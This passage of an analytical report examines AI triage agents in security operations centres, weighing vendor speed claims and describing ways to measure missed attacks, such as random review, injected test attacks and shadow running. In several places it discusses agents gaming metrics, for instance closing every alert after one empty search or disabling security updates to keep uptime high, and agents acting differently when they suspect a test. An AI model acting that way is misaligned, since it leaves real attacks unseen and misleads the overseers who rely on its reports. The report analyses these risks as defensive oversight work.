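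Missed attacks probably don't explain the whole 30% fall. The study uses the logarithms of resolution times, which in effect compares geometric means, and a few very long incidents affect a geometric mean much less than an ordinary average. In the earlier example with 1,000 alerts, wrongly closing 4 of 10 attacks cut the ordinary average by 30%, but it would cut the geometric mean by only about 2%. A 30% fall in the geometric mean therefore suggests that analysts resolved a large share of their incidents faster. For the same reason, this measure would barely change if analysts started missing 40% of attacks.

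It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from Copilot. A SOC might buy Copilot in the same month that it gets a bigger budget and hires more analysts. Organisations that expect to benefit most are the most likely to buy it, and the study counted only adopters that had used it at least 200 times. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects from Copilot's.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), Microsoft reports that administrators with Copilot were 35% more accurate and 30% faster than those without it. But they were doing IT administration tasks, which don't involve searching for a few attacks among hundreds of harmless alerts.

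### What analysts did with an agent's verdicts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two of the researchers worked as tier 1 analysts in a university's SOC and built a triage agent called the Companion. The agent searches the logs, identifies the device and person involved, looks up addresses in threat databases and drafts a report with a verdict. It can't close tickets, so an analyst always makes the final decision.

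Six experienced analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion between late April and July 2026. The table compares the Companion's draft verdicts with the analysts' final ones. Some of the counts are derived from the published totals.

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
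| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts made the draft verdict less suspicious on 34 tickets and more suspicious on 2. They accepted all 38 benign drafts. Those drafts may all have been right, or the analysts may have checked them less carefully than the suspicious ones. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, but Banstola and colleagues suggest doing so as a next step.

Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule that flags traffic to Cloudflare tunnels. These tunnels can make a device reachable from the internet, and students at the university often set them up. The Companion lacked this context, which the analysts had. The analysts were probably right in nearly every case, but they relied on how common harmless tunnels are rather than on evidence about each tunnel. An attacker on that network could use the same kind of tunnel and be mistaken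 for a student.

The analysts caught some of the agent's mistakes. In one case, the agent treated malware mentioned in an alert's reference material as if it had been found on the computer. In another, it invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst discovered by asking where the address had come from.

At first, analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages behind each lookup, so analysts could see the evidence without repeating the search. In the last four weeks, 48% of the SOC's tickets went through the Companion. Screenshots help an analyst spot an invented result, but they can't show what the agent would have found in a log it never searched, and early closure often depends on such gaps.

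Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, compared with the analysts' own estimates of how long they took before. One analyst estimated 15 minutes for a usual ticket and took a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion. Another estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and took a median of 20.6 minutes with the Companion. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, so they may have picked ones they expected it to handle well.

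### Asking a chatbot for help

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler use of language models. Over ten months in 2023 and 2024, 45 analysts at eSentire, which monitors other companies' networks, sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. They mostly asked it to explain commands and technical data or to improve their writing. GPT-4 had no access to the security operations center's systems, and the analysts made the triage decisions themselves.

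Singh and colleagues studied how analysts behaved, so they didn't score GPT-4's answers. A wrong explanation could lead an analyst to close an alert too early, for example if the model described a malicious command as routine maintenance. Giving analysts more explanation doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which analysts made little use of a deployed explainable-AI tool and were no more accurate with it.

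### A telecom network that reports 40% lower times

A large telecom operator uses a system of AI agents to protect the core of a 5G network and lets them take some actions by themselves. A builder of the system describes it in InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*. One agent classifies events, others write detection rules or propose responses, and a reviewer agent checks each proposal against fixed rules. The builder reports that mean time to detect and mean time to respond each fell by about 40%.

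These figures come from the operator's own benchmark and incident records, and they compare the new system with its predecessor on the same classes of incident. The operator changed the whole architecture, so the agents may account for only part of the improvement. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system, at Orange Innovation, as still in development in June 2026 with a rollout under way. Both averages also exclude undetected attacks, so they could fall even if the new system missed more attacks.

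Most events never reach a language model. A conventional anomaly detector compares each event with recent traffic, forwards the unusual ones to the agents and drops the rest after recording summary figures. The operator can tighten the threshold "under operational stress" to reduce the load on the language models and keep the system responsive. But an intrusion could cause that stress, and the agents could then examine a smaller share of events while the attacker was in the network.

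The reviewer's rules also guard mainly against agents doing too much. They require approval to isolate a machine, change a firewall or deploy a detection rule, but they don't list dropping an event among the actions that need approval. Cases that match no rule go to an analyst. In a sample message, one agent asks another for test cases and a detection rule with a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, but sets no limit on the share of attacks that the rule may miss.

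### A randomised test with two alerts

The best-known controlled test of a triage product is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It compared analysts working with and without Dropzone AI's product. Those with the product finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate.

According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the study randomly assigned 148 people to the two groups. The control group used the standard tools AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Everyone investigated the same two alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud files and one about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The researchers scored the answers against experts' model answers.

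Random assignment makes this study better evidence of a causal effect than Microsoft's comparison of adopters and non-adopters. It is also one of the few tests that measured both accuracy and speed. But both alerts had already been escalated, and the study focused on cases where a human must validate a malicious finding, so it didn't test the decision that matters most for early closure, whether to escalate an alert at all. With only two alerts, it also couldn't show how analysts perform after a long run of harmless ones.

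Dropzone AI had an interest in the result. IT Brief New Zealand describes the company as a corporate member of the Alliance that supported the project, and reports the Alliance's statement that Dropzone did not influence the findings. In *Beyond the Hype*, the company promotes the study with the words "Real analysts. Real alerts. Real results", although the Alliance describes the scenarios as simulated.

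### What suppliers advertise

Vendors' own figures are weaker evidence, because each company chooses what to publish. In Dropzone AI's *SANS SOC Survey Report 2025*, an executive at the IT services company CBTS says Dropzone's product took over about 30% to 50% of CBTS's alert volume. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents a survey of 250 security staff for Prophet Security, which also sells triage agents. Respondents already using AI reported that investigation time fell by about a third on average.

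Here are those claims next to two from earlier sections:

| Source | Claim | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI | 30–50% of alert volume taken over at one customer | Volume |
| Kohgadai | Investigation time down by about a third | Users' own estimates of speed |
| Ontinue | 97% of customer incidents resolved by automation | Closures |
| Elastic | 92% of verdicts correct | Agreement with analysts |

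A product that closed every alert immediately would do well on the first three, and on the fourth too if most alerts were harmless.

Vendors can also turn independent test results into speed claims. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tests managed security services by attacking a test network and recording what each provider reports. It publishes the results without ranking the providers. The 2024 results included each provider's mean time to detect, and CrowdStrike advertised its time of four minutes as the fastest.

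Ranking providers by mean time to detect can make a provider look worse for detecting more. Suppose one provider detects ten easy steps of an attack after 5 minutes each and misses five hard ones. Its mean time to detect is 5 minutes. A second provider detects the same ten steps equally fast and also finds the five hard ones after an hour each. Its mean is 23 minutes, so it looks more than four times slower. Buyers need to consider both the mean time and the number of steps detected.

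Some suppliers, including Palo Alto Networks and Ontinue, argue against such headline metrics. The telecom system's builder would instead measure how long after a new type of threat appears the SOC has a working detection for it. That time is harder to improve by closing tickets, but it doesn't cover what happens after the detection fires, so a SOC could deploy a new rule within a day and still have an agent that closes the rule's alerts.

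### How agreement can look like accuracy

Many SOCs judge an agent by how often its verdicts match those of experienced analysts. In Kohgadai's survey, 30% of AI users reported at least 90% agreement, 44% reported 70% to 89%, and 22% reported 50% to 69%. Agents with similar agreement rates can differ greatly in how many attacks they catch, even though the rates look like accuracy scores.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts come from attacks. The analysts escalate five of these and wrongly close the other five along with all the harmless alerts. Compare two agents with their record:

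| | Escalates all 10 attacks | Closes every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the analysts | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Missed-attack rate | 0% | 100% |

The first agent disagrees with the analysts on the five attacks the analysts missed, and the second disagrees on the five they caught, so both get the same agreement score.

A developer who tries to increase an agent's agreement with analysts may also make it less suspicious. In the university study, the Companion's verdict matched the analyst's on 72 of 108 tickets, or 67%. If it had called the 15 tunnel alerts benign, agreement would have risen to 81%. That change might be sensible, since the analysts understood their network better. But if one of those tunnels had belonged to an attacker, the agent would have missed the attack and still received a higher score.

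The problem grows if the SOC gives an agent more autonomy as its agreement with analysts rises. Kohgadai reports that the teams with the largest gains do this. Agreement is useful for finding cases to discuss, and a sudden drop may reveal a fault. To judge whether an agent can safely close alerts alone, the SOC also needs a separate check for attacks that both the agent and the analysts might miss.

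### The case for letting agents examine every alert

Vendors reasonably respond to worries about agents wrongly closing alerts by pointing out that SOCs already leave many alerts unopened. An agent that reviews those alerts and misses some attacks may still catch more than a team that never opens them.

Surveys suggest that many alerts go uninvestigated, though they disagree on the numbers. In Kohgadai's survey, organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% of respondents said that at least one alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organisations fully investigated them all. Both surveys come from companies that sell a solution to this problem, but the general finding is plausible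 given how thinly staffed SOCs such as Capita's are.

Whether an agent improves matters depends on what it replaces. Let $s$ be the share of alerts that analysts open, $h$ the share of attacks they catch among those, and $a$ the share of attacks the agent catches. If attacks are spread evenly across the alerts, replacing the analysts' triage with the agent's catches more attacks when

$$a > s \times h$$

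Suppose there are ten attacks, analysts catch 90% of those they look at, and an agent catches 60% of all ten. With Dropzone's figure, the analysts open 45% of the alerts and catch about four attacks. The agent would catch six, which is an improvement even though it misses 40%. With Kohgadai's figure, the analysts open 72% of the alerts and catch between six and seven attacks, so the same agent would catch slightly fewer than they do.

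The calculation probably makes the agent look better than it is, because analysts tend to open the most serious alerts first instead of choosing at random. If the 45% they open contain eight of the ten attacks, they already catch about seven.

Giving the agent only the alerts that nobody would have opened avoids most of this risk. In the evenly spread example with 45% of alerts opened, the analysts would still catch four attacks and the agent would add about three. If the unopened alerts contained only two attacks, the agent would add one on average. It can't cause the analysts to miss attacks they would have caught, unless its escalations take up so much of their time that they open fewer alerts.

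An agent can also start sooner than an analyst. In Kohgadai's survey, analysts took an average of 55 minutes to pick up an alert, and a thorough investigation took another 75. Kohgadai cites a more recent CrowdStrike report in which criminals' average breakout time was 29 minutes. An agent that reads the alert within a minute could give analysts a chance to stop the attack before it spreads.

An agent could also game the "every alert investigated" metric, reaching 100% coverage by running one failed search on each alert and closing it. This would clear the backlog that showed the SOC had more alerts than it could handle. A manager who previously saw 550 unread alerts would instead see 550 alerts recorded as harmless, and might turn down a request for more staff.

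### How widely SOCs use and trust AI

The surveys count adoption in different ways. The SANS figure of 79% covers any AI or machine-learning tool, including much older technology. In TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), 57% of surveyed organisations with a SOC had deployed AI in it. Kohgadai reports that 40% were running AI in August 2026 and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. In Dropzone's November survey, 39% had AI in full production. A reasonable guess is that around two-fifths of surveyed SOCs use recent AI tools in daily work, though companies that sell these tools may survey people who are unusually interested in them.

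Satisfaction is lower than adoption. The Hacker News' *Only 10% of SOCs Say They're Getting Excellent Value From AI* covers a SOC-CMM survey of about 200 SOCs from early 2026. About 10% reported excellent value from AI, 19% reported good value, and 71% reported some value or none. The analyst firm Gartner forecasts that 70% of SOCs will pilot AI agents but only 15% will see results, according to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), an article sponsored by Prophet Security.

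Most SOCs still limit what AI can do on its own. *Chapter 3* of a survey report by the security vendor Darktrace found that 74% of respondents were limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improved. An article on the Cloud Security Alliance website adds that 86% did not allow even small remediation actions without human oversight. These answers mainly concern actions such as isolating a computer. A SOC can forbid an agent to isolate computers and still let it close alerts, which may seem safer because closing an alert doesn't visibly break anything.

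Of the roughly 100 AI users in the Kohgadai survey, 57% had a human review every verdict before closure. The other 43% may close some alerts without review, though no respondent gave AI full unsupervised autonomy. Only 32% tested verdicts against labelled data or simulated attacks, and 19% relied on the supplier's accuracy figures.

People can also gradually stop following a rule that a human must review every verdict. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). One manager predicted that people would skip a review because the model had been working well, then skip another, until it was making most of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted they didn't always check a model's output.

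Practitioners rated over-reliance as the highest risk, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. Most preferred AI that assists analysts over AI that decides, and a majority thought it should lean towards false positives. One security chief described the change in worries as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". That chief's company already uses a language model to help triage impossible-travel alerts like the one from Manchester and Singapore.

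Many interviewees felt they had to adopt AI anyway, because competitors and attackers were doing so. Thurner and colleagues recruited people who already had experience with language models, so the sample may be more enthusiastic about them than the profession as a whole. This makes the interviewees' caution about letting models make decisions more striking.

### What contracts and prices reward

The way a SOC pays for an agent can also favour closing alerts early. When Kohgadai asked AI users how they judge these tools, 61% named faster response, 52% better round-the-clock coverage and 46% fewer false positives for humans to review. A supplier that wants to renew its contract will try to improve these measures, and none of them gets worse when the agent closes an alert for a real attack and nobody finds out.

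Different pricing schemes create different incentives:

- **A fixed fee per alert or per year.** The supplier keeps whatever it doesn't spend on investigation. At 1,000 alerts a day, running AIDA instead of Direct-Prompt would cost about $34,000 more a year.
- **A fee per resolved alert.** The supplier earns more by closing an alert than by escalating it, so this is close to paying for early closure.
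- **A charge for computing used.** The supplier earns more from longer investigations, but the customer has a reason to cut them short.

A supplier that cares about its reputation may resist these incentives, because a single well-publicised missed breach could cost it more than years of savings on searches.

The customer's own finances can push in the same direction. Casoria and colleagues calculated the most a SOC could invest in a highly accurate model and still be confident of a net gain. With little uncertainty about the model's performance, the limit was about 10% of the SOC's normal operating costs. Removing the cost of correcting the model's errors raised the limit to only 20%, while letting the model work without human review raised it to between 80% and 90%. In these simulations, which assume that every error is detected, most of the financial gain therefore comes from removing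 the analyst from the decision.

A contract could balance this by charging the supplier for missed attacks. A penalty for missing real breaches would rarely apply, because breaches are uncommon and the two sides could argue for months about who was at fault. If the customer planted test attacks, both sides could check the results, and the customer could set the penalty high enough to make careful investigation worth its cost.

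## Methods for checking closed alerts and what each can detect

A customer has to find missed attacks before it can charge a supplier for them, and a SOC needs the same information to decide whether its own agent should keep closing alerts. Analysts normally find out whether an alert was a real attack only if the agent escalates it. To learn about closed alerts, the SOC has to reinvestigate them, compare the agent's decisions with someone else's, or plant attacks of its own.

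### Random review of closed alerts

The most direct check is to pick closed alerts at random and investigate them again from the original logs. Let $q$ be the share of closures that hide an attack. If reviewers recognise every attack they see, the chance that $n$ reviews find at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one closure in 1,000 hides an attack, 300 reviews have a 26% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance takes 2,995 reviews, which would cost about $75,000 at the $25 per review used earlier. Reviewers who recognise only 80% of attacks would need 3,744 reviews for the same 95% chance.

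If reviewers check 300 closed alerts and find no missed attacks, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 1% of closures being missed attacks. In a SOC where 1% of alerts come from attacks, an agent that closes every alert would also have missed attacks in 1% of its closures. There, 300 clean reviews are only just enough to rule out an agent that misses every attack.

With the invented costs used earlier, closing an alert made sense only if the chance of an attack was below 1 in 20,000. Showing that an agent's closures meet this standard even on average would take about 60,000 reviews that find no attacks and cost $1.5 million. Random review therefore can't realistically show that an agent is good enough, though it can expose a bad one. Its great advantage is that it samples real alerts, so it can find kinds of attack that nobody thought to test for.

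Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe how Expel, a company that monitors other firms' networks, reviews its analysts' work every day. Expel uses a factory inspection standard that sets how many items to check from each batch. The current edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). About 500 alerts reach Expel's analysts on a typical day. Software picks 20 at random from the day and night shifts, and an inspector goes through a check sheet for each. The day's work fails if the inspector finds more than four defects.

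This daily check works well for common faults. For example, it showed that analysts were investigating Amazon cloud alerts in different ways, and Expel then automated those investigations. But a SOC that made some mistake on 20% of its alerts would still pass on 63% of days. If one alert in 1,000 were a missed attack, reviewing 20 alerts a day would find one on only 2% of days. A year's 7,300 reviews would almost certainly find at least one, so the running total is more useful for detecting rare misses than the daily pass mark.

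A limit of four defects also makes no sense for missed attacks, since even one is serious. Expel fixes and records every defect it finds, even on days that pass the check. A SOC that copies the method should also investigate the cause of every missed attack.

### Reviewing more of the risky closures

A SOC can get more from the same number of reviews by concentrating on closures that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent closes 30,000 alerts in a month and 30 of them hide attacks. The SOC marks 3,000 closures as risky, and these contain 24 of the 30. It can afford 300 reviews:

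| How the SOC splits its reviews | Chance of finding at least one missed attack |
|---|---|
| At random across all closures | 26% |
| 200 risky closures and 100 others | About 80% |
| 300 risky closures | About 90% |

The last option is the best way to find a missed attack, but it gives the SOC no information about the other 27,000 closures, so the mixed sample is usually better.

The SOC then has to reweight the result, because it deliberately looked where mistakes were likely. In the mixed sample, each risky closure reviewed stands for 15 closures (3,000/200), and each of the others stands for 270 (27,000/100). If reviewers find two missed attacks among the risky closures and none among the others, the estimate is

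$$2 \times 15 + 0 \times 270 = 30 \text{ missed attacks}$$

or 0.1% of closures. Without the weights, the SOC would report 2 in 300, or 0.67%, which is nearly seven times too high. The estimate of 30 is still very rough. Finding nothing in 100 ordinary closures allows a rate of up to 3% in that group, which would mean about 800 more missed attacks.

Tests of agents suggest treating closures as risky when the agent found no records. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, 18.4% of these closures were attack alerts, compared with 8.9% of the other closures. It is also sensible to treat closures as risky when they rest on text an attacker could have written. The agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which closures are risky, since some models in Canale's study gave the same confidence for every answer.

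### Injected attacks

Attacks are so rare that reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless alerts. A SOC can avoid this by planting simulated attacks and checking what happens to them. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, describe a free tool for doing so. They took the idea from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory that tests its detection system with artificial signals. The tool works in four steps:

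1. Its users build a library of recorded network traffic, in which each recording covers one stage of an attack, such as scanning for weaknesses or breaking in.
2. The tool joins several recordings into a complete attack and rewrites the internet addresses to fit the organisation's network.
3. It plays the attack into the SOC's sensors at a time the analysts don't know. It can use the live network or a separate copy fed with recorded traffic.
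4. It compares the analysts' reports with the known details of the attack.

Rosso and colleagues tested the method on 124 master's students, who worked in 63 groups as tier 1 analysts. The students used a copy of a real university SOC for 50 minutes. About half the groups had the default detection rules. The others had the same rules minus 2,753 that this university didn't need, which flag policy matters such as the use of chat software. Dropping those rules didn't remove any alerts about the two injected attacks.

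One attack imitated the Mirai botnet and raised several high-priority alerts, while the other, a break-in through a mail server, raised only one. Among groups with the default rules, 28% reported the mail-server attack, compared with 55% of groups with fewer rules, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.03). For the Mirai attack, the figures were 31% and 39%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Injecting attacks therefore measured the harm done by irrelevant alerts, which counting closed tickets can't do.

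The students knew that at least one attack was coming, and they earned exam credit for finding an attacker. They faced no penalty for reporting harmless activity, and most of their reports weren't about the injected attacks. Working analysts have more skill but much less reason to expect an attack, so these percentages are weak evidence of how they would perform. The experiment also included only two attacks, which is too few to show which kinds a SOC tends to miss.

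Scoring a triage agent is easier, because the SOC only has to record whether the agent closed or escalated each injected alert. Suppose it closes 5 of 50. The estimated missed-attack rate is $\hat p = 0.1$, and a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true rates that fit this result. With $n = 50$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 4\% \text{ to } 21\%$$

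With 50 misses in 500 injections, the range narrows to 8% to 13%. Even the wide range is far more informative than what random review could provide for the same effort. If one closure in 1,000 hides an attack, reviewers would have to check about 50,000 closures to find 50 attacks.

The formula assumes that the injections are independent. Fifty copies of one password-guessing attack are closer to a single test, and the result would not show how the agent handles data theft.

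### Making the test realistic

An agent can do well on injected attacks because they resemble its training examples. Some of Canale's models closed far more alerts about attack types that he had left out of their training. The SOC should therefore reserve some attack types for measurement and report those results separately. Once a developer has tuned the agent on one of these types, that type no longer shows how the agent handles unfamiliar attacks.

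Injected attacks also have to look like ordinary traffic. If they always start on the hour, or use an address that appears nowhere else in the logs, the agent can escalate them without being good at spotting attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation. If a triage agent is more careful when it suspects a test, the SOC will underestimate how many real attacks the agent misses.

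Replayed traffic can also penalise the better investigation. SAIBERSOC mainly injects network packets, so the computer that the attack supposedly took over has no malware or strange logins. An agent that checks only the network data might escalate the alert, while a more thorough agent might look at the computer, find it clean, and wrongly close the alert. A test of triage agents would need other records, such as system logs, which Rosso and colleagues say users can add.

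The SOC should also delete the injected cases from the agent's case history after each test. Elastic's agents read a month of past cases before reaching a verdict, and an agent that does this could learn to recognize the tests.

Red-team and purple-team exercises, in which specialists carry out real attacks on the organisation within agreed limits, can produce more convincing evidence. The attacks leave traces on every system they touch and also show whether the detection tools raise an alert. But these exercises take skilled people a long time, so a SOC gets few results from them. An agent that escalated all three attacks in an exercise could still have a missed-attack rate as high as 63%.

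### Running the agent beside analysts

Before letting an agent close alerts, a SOC can have it give verdicts on live alerts while analysts still handle every one. This costs little beyond the computing, and it tests the agent on the organisation's own mix of alerts. It also produces a list of disagreements to investigate.

The disagreements can even give a rough idea of how many attacks both sides missed. Suppose the agent escalates 40 real attacks over several months, analysts escalate 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The agent caught 30 of the analysts' 50, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all attacks, its 40 imply a total of

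$$\frac{40 \times 50}{30} \approx 67$$

Together they found 60, so about seven attacks escaped both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

The method works only if the agent and the analysts make their mistakes independently, and they often won't. An attack that leaves few traces is hard for both to detect, and neither can find evidence in a log the SOC doesn't collect. The true number missed by both would then be higher than seven.

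The analysts also have to decide before they see the agent's verdict. At Elastic, analysts see the verdict with the alert, in a summary by another agent that is instructed to write for "an analyst who has 5 seconds", with "no hedging". Agreement under these conditions is weak evidence of accuracy. Analysts can mark a verdict as wrong and explain why, but this is optional, so a verdict may be unmarked because nobody checked it.

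A trial like this can also be too short. A SOC with ten attack alerts a day would see about 300 in a month, while one with an attack alert every two weeks would see two. The second SOC would learn a lot about how its agent handles harmless alerts but almost nothing about missed attacks, so it would need injected attacks as well.

### Second reviewers and shared mistakes

A second analyst or agent can also check closures while the triage agent is in use. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards institute, mentions security teams experimenting with agents that check each other.

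Agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, 26 attack alerts were missed by all five GPT-4.1 approaches, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent. A second agent built on a different model might do better, but it would still miss attacks that the available logs don't show.

Human reviewers may defer to the agent. Let $d$ be the share of closures that a reviewer accepts without really checking, and $h$ the share of wrong closures that the reviewer spots when checking properly. The review then catches

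$$(1-d) \times h$$

of the wrong closures. A reviewer who would spot 90% but waves through 70% catches only 27%. If the SOC assumes that its reviewers find everything, it will think the agent makes about a quarter as many mistakes as it really does.

A SOC can measure how much reviewers defer to the agent by testing them with injected attacks. When the agent wrongly closes one, the SOC leaves the alert in the review queue without a label and checks whether the reviewer catches it. Hiding the agent's verdict and explanation until the reviewer has decided should reduce deference, although each review will take longer.

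Those reviews take analysts away from live alerts. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance recommends using the Kingman equation, a formula for waiting times in queues, to monitor a team's capacity. The average wait is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the team's time that is taken up. Going from 70% busy to 80% busy raises the wait by about 70%. The article adds that the quality of decisions drops sharply above about 70%. That claim comes from experience rather than from the equation, but it is a good reason to budget separate time for reviews.

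### Reopened cases and later searches

The easiest check is to count how many closed cases the SOC later reopens. A new alert, a call from a customer or a warning from another company might prompt it to reopen a case. The count includes only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, so a low count could mean either that the agent rarely closes real attacks or that nobody is looking for the ones it missed.

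Counting reopened cases is also slow. Interserve took about a month to discover that its attacker was still there, so last month's count will probably keep rising. The SOC should compare months only after allowing each the same time for cases to be reopened, such as 90 days.

When analysts confirm an incident, they can also look for earlier closed alerts involving the same accounts, devices and addresses. They may find, for example, that the agent closed four alerts about an intruder before it escalated the fifth. In that case the SOC caught the attack, but later than it could have, and the four closed alerts show where the agent's judgement failed.

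Threat hunters start with new information about an attack and search old data for signs of it. For example, after CrowdStrike exposed the tampered 3CX app, a company could have used one search to find every alert it had dismissed about that app. A single hunt can check thousands of closed alerts, but only for attacks that someone already knows how to recognise. Old logs may also be missing or hard to access. Because hunters choose where to look, their findings can't be used to calculate a missed-attack rate.

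### When a check becomes a target

Any of these checks can itself be gamed. If managers reward a low number of reopened cases, analysts can open a new ticket instead of reopening the old one. If they reward the share of injected attacks caught, whoever plans the injections may choose easy ones, or an engineer may write a detection rule that recognises the test traffic. Reviewers who are responsible for the agent's results have a reason not to find mistakes.

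It helps to have someone outside the SOC choose the injected attacks and draw the review samples. The SOC can also compare the results of its checks. If the agent catches 98% of injected attacks but reviewers keep finding missed attacks among the alerts it closed, the injections are probably too easy or too recognisable.

### What official guidance recommends

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance that discusses metric gaming under the name "specification gaming". Its example is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

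The agencies recommend testing for such behaviour before deployment, with scenarios beyond the usual training conditions. They also suggest varying the timing and circumstances of evaluations. They say agents should gain independence gradually, lose it after failures, and stop and escalate to a human when uncertain. After deployment, the agencies want people to audit the agent's work and automated tools to analyse its logs.

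They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a human must approve an action. A playbook that closes alerts whenever the agent reports high confidence comes close to breaking this rule, because the agent's own confidence score determines whether a human reviews the alert, even though the operator sets the threshold.

This advice is sensible, but a SOC has to decide how many closures to review and what missed-attack rate is acceptable before applying it, because the guidance specifies neither. The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and people could disagree about whether closing alerts is one.

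*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that interim guidance from August by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose any technical controls. A human may approve each step, supervise from a distance, or not be involved at all, and the controls should get stronger as human involvement decreases. The NCSC also advises against relying on the safety features built into the model.

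In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the same way attackers do. An attacker's tool can detect whether a break-in worked, but defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Chismon suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

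For this purpose, an alert closure that nobody will check is better treated as irreversible. Closing an alert looks safe by some of these standards because it affects one ticket, breaks nothing, and can be undone by anyone who reopens the case. But people reopen a case only if they learn that the closure was wrong, and by then the attacker may have had weeks to act.

### Whether to report ticket counts at all

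Experts disagree about what SOCs should do with speed and volume figures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chismon would keep ticket numbers inside the SOC and thinks organisations choose them largely because they are easy to present to non-specialists.

Other sources would keep the metrics but never report them alone. Forrester calls a single metric useless unless it is compared with a related one. For instance, a SOC that detects attacks quickly but raises many false alarms may be able to wait for more context before raising an alert. The Cloud Security Alliance article keeps the usual time metrics as the main measures and adds quality standards.

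CyberCX's *Measurements that matter* proposes pairing each measure with a "counter measure", such as incidents triaged per day with the accuracy of the analyst's classifications. Managers would pick measures at random each week or month, so that nobody can aim for just one. This might work for people, who would have to do reasonably well on every measure to be safe, but it would do much less for an agent in training. If the reward switches at random between speed and accuracy, training pushes the agent towards the best average score, which is much the same as rewarding a fixed mix of the two.

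Pairing metrics also fails if the second metric doesn't reflect missed attacks. When attacks are rare, missing them barely lowers classification accuracy, so an agent that closes every alert would score very well on both of CyberCX's paired metrics.

Chismon is right that a ticket count on its own does more harm than good in a board report. But hiding all workload figures can also keep the board from seeing serious problems. Capita's records showed that it was answering most of its serious alerts late, which a board would need to know when deciding on staffing. A reasonable compromise is to report a speed or volume figure outside the SOC only alongside a figure for missed attacks, and to leave it out if the SOC hasn't measured missed attacks.

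### A paired scorecard

Such a report could look like this for the SOC whose agent closed 30,000 alerts in a month. The agent also escalated 600 alerts, and analysts confirmed 270 of them as attacks. The SOC injected 50 attacks, including 20 of types absent from the agent's training, and excluded the injected attacks from the speed and volume figures. All the numbers are invented, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

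| Speed or volume | Result | Missed attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for the agent to close a harmless alert | 1 minute | Closures that hid an attack | About 30 of 30,000, from 2 found in 300 reviews |
| Median time for the agent to escalate a real incident | 3 minutes | Injected attacks that the agent closed | 5 of 50 (4–21%) |
| Autonomous closure rate | 98% | Injected attacks of unfamiliar types that the agent closed | 4 of 20 (8–42%) |
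| Median time from escalation to containment of a real incident | 95 minutes | Escalated injections that analysts closed | 2 of 45 (1–15%) |
| Alerts still open after an hour | 40 | Escalated injections that nobody had opened after an hour | 3 of 45 (2–18%) |

The scorecard has no overall MTTR, because one average for harmless alerts and real incidents would improve whenever the agent wrongly closed an attack. Reporting the two separately removes most of that reward. The SOC still counts missed attacks as harmless alerts that the agent closed quickly, so the scorecard includes the right-hand columns to reveal them.

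The two estimates of the agent's missed-attack rate happen to agree at 10%. Based on the reviews and the 270 confirmed attacks, the agent missed an estimated 30 of 300 real attacks, and it closed 5 of the 50 injected ones. Analysts then closed two more injected attacks, so the SOC as a whole missed 7 of the 50.

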